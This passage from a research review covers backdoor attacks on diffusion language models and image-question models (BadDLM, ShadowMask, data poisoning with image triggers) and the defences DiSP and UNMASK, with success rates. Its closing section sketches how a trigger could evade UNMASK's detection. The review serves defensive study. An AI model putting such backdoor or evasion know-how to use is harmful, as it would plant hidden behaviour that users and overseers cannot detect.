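Further training on clean data for 15 epochs, three times as many as the attacker used, lowered BadDLM's success rate only slightly. Zhai and colleagues also tried BEEAR, a backdoor removal method for left-to-right models, and assumed that the defender knew the target. After 15 epochs of BEEAR, the backdoors still succeeded 58% to 70% of the time, and MMLU accuracy had dropped from 65% to between 55% and 58%.

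Cao and colleagues tested two ways of altering the prompt before it reaches a ShadowMask model. The first deletes random tokens. Deleting 10% of the prompt removes a single-token trigger only 10% of the time, so this defence could never have worked well against such a trigger. At that rate, even a clean model's pass rate was below 70%. The second method has another language model paraphrase the prompt. With an emoji as the trigger, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 94.92%, while the pass rate fell from 82.81% to 66.41%. In the paper's example, the paraphrase kept the emoji, so a paraphraser told to drop unnecessary symbols might do better.

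### Using the backdoored model to clean its own data

Wan and colleagues used plain data poisoning to plant backdoors in LLaDA-V and LaViDa, two models that answer questions about images, and also developed a defence. The trigger, a small black square in the image, made the model refuse to answer, insert a fixed phrase, or describe a dog as a boat. They poisoned 20% to 40% of the training data, a far larger share than in the ShadowMask tests.

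The defence, DiSP (Diffusion Self-Purification), relies on these models' ability to work with partly masked input. It converts each image into tokens and estimates how much the model's first predictions would change if each token were masked. It then masks the most influential 30% of the image tokens for LLaDA-V, or 50% for LaViDa. This usually covers the trigger and leaves enough of the image for a sensible answer. The backdoored model then answers every question in the training set using the masked images, and these answers replace the old ones. Finally, DiSP fine-tunes the model on the full images with the new answers.

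| Backdoor | LLaDA-V: before | LLaDA-V: all poison removed | LLaDA-V: DiSP | LaViDa: before | LaViDa: all poison removed | LaViDa: DiSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 98.5% | 95% | 1% | 93.5% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| Inserted phrase | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Dog described as a boat | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The "all poison removed" columns show the attack's success after retraining on data from which a perfect detector had deleted every poisoned example. DiSP did as well or better without knowing which examples were poisoned. Deleting those examples leaves no data to correct the model's response to the trigger. DiSP keeps the triggered images and pairs them with normal answers, so the model learns to ignore the square.

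DiSP had to mask the right image tokens to work. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens, or none, the backdoors still succeeded at least 88% of the time. DiSP also worked when the trigger was a patch of noise, squares in all four corners, or a faint picture blended over the whole image.

DiSP needs the poisoned training set, so it suits a company that has fine-tuned a model on somebody else's data, but not a user who has only downloaded a checkpoint.

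### UNMASK: finding the trigger in a text prompt

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, which needs only the model and a small set of clean prompts. Developers of both May attacks co-wrote the paper. UNMASK gives each word or word fragment in the prompt a two-part score.

The first part, influence, measures how much the token affects the answer. UNMASK replaces the token with a mask and uses the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the answer change. It does this only at the first step, when the answer is still all masks, and averages over the five answer positions that changed most. NaviT2I similarly removes one word at a time from prompts for image models. Influence alone can't separate a trigger from an ordinary word that the answer depends on, such as "shoes" in a question about shoes.

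The second part therefore measures how independent the token is of the rest of the prompt. A masked diffusion model can predict a missing word in the prompt as easily as one in the answer. Let c be the probability it gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m the probability when the whole prompt is masked. Then

independence = m / (m + c)

Suppose the model gives "sudo" a probability of 0.0001 when the whole prompt is masked and 0.00001 when the rest of the prompt, a question about running shoes, is visible. The independence of "sudo" is then 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.00001) = 0.91. If the probability of "shoes" rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 when the rest of the question is visible, its independence is only 0.001. UNMASK multiplies each token's influence by its independence and flags the prompt if any token's score exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

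Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, eight with BadDLM and 32 with ShadowMask. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven methods adapted from other models. The highest-scoring token was the trigger more than 99% of the time. If only one prompt in a thousand were triggered, however, that threshold would produce about 50 false alarms for each real detection.

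Both parts of the score, influence and independence, contribute to detection. For BadDLM's brand backdoor on LLaDA, influence alone was no better than guessing. For ShadowMask on the same model, independence alone detected 66% of triggered prompts, while the combined score detected 99%.

The check is quick because it needs only one prediction step. It took 0.09 to 0.95 seconds per prompt on one H200 graphics card, and generating a full answer took 5 to 63 times as long. The trigger also has the most influence at the first step. In three models that the researchers followed through generation, that influence had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its starting value after 16 of 128 steps. By then the model has filled in much of the target, and those words determine the rest.

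### Removing the backdoor, and getting around UNMASK

Once UNMASK has found the trigger, it removes the backdoor much as *Sealing The Backdoor* does for image models, using a frozen copy of the backdoored model as the teacher. Training pushes the model's first-step predictions, with and without the trigger, towards the teacher's predictions for the clean prompt. After 600 steps on 512 clean prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. The average quality of clean answers was 3.57 before and 3.56 after on a five-point scale, but for the brand backdoor on Dream the score fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

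Longer triggers are harder for UNMASK to find because it masks one token at a time, leaving the rest of the trigger in place. Wang and colleagues retrained BadDLM on LLaDA with three phrases of two or three tokens. In eight of the 12 tests, UNMASK still detected every triggered prompt, but for "beautiful butterfly gone" with the brand backdoor it detected only 61%. UNMASK also found the common words "please", "given" and "function" every time when they were triggers at the start of a prompt.

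Wang and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoor by penalising any change that the trigger made to the first-step predictions. Even the weakest penalty in their results cut the backdoor's success from 82% to 6%. However, they tested this on only one backdoor, and their mathematics shows a possible way around UNMASK, which compares the predictions for each answer position separately. A trigger could alter which words appear together without changing any of those predictions. For example, two positions might each hold "yes" or "no" with equal probability, but agree without the trigger and disagree with it. UNMASK would detect no difference at the first step. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can train a useful backdoor of this kind.
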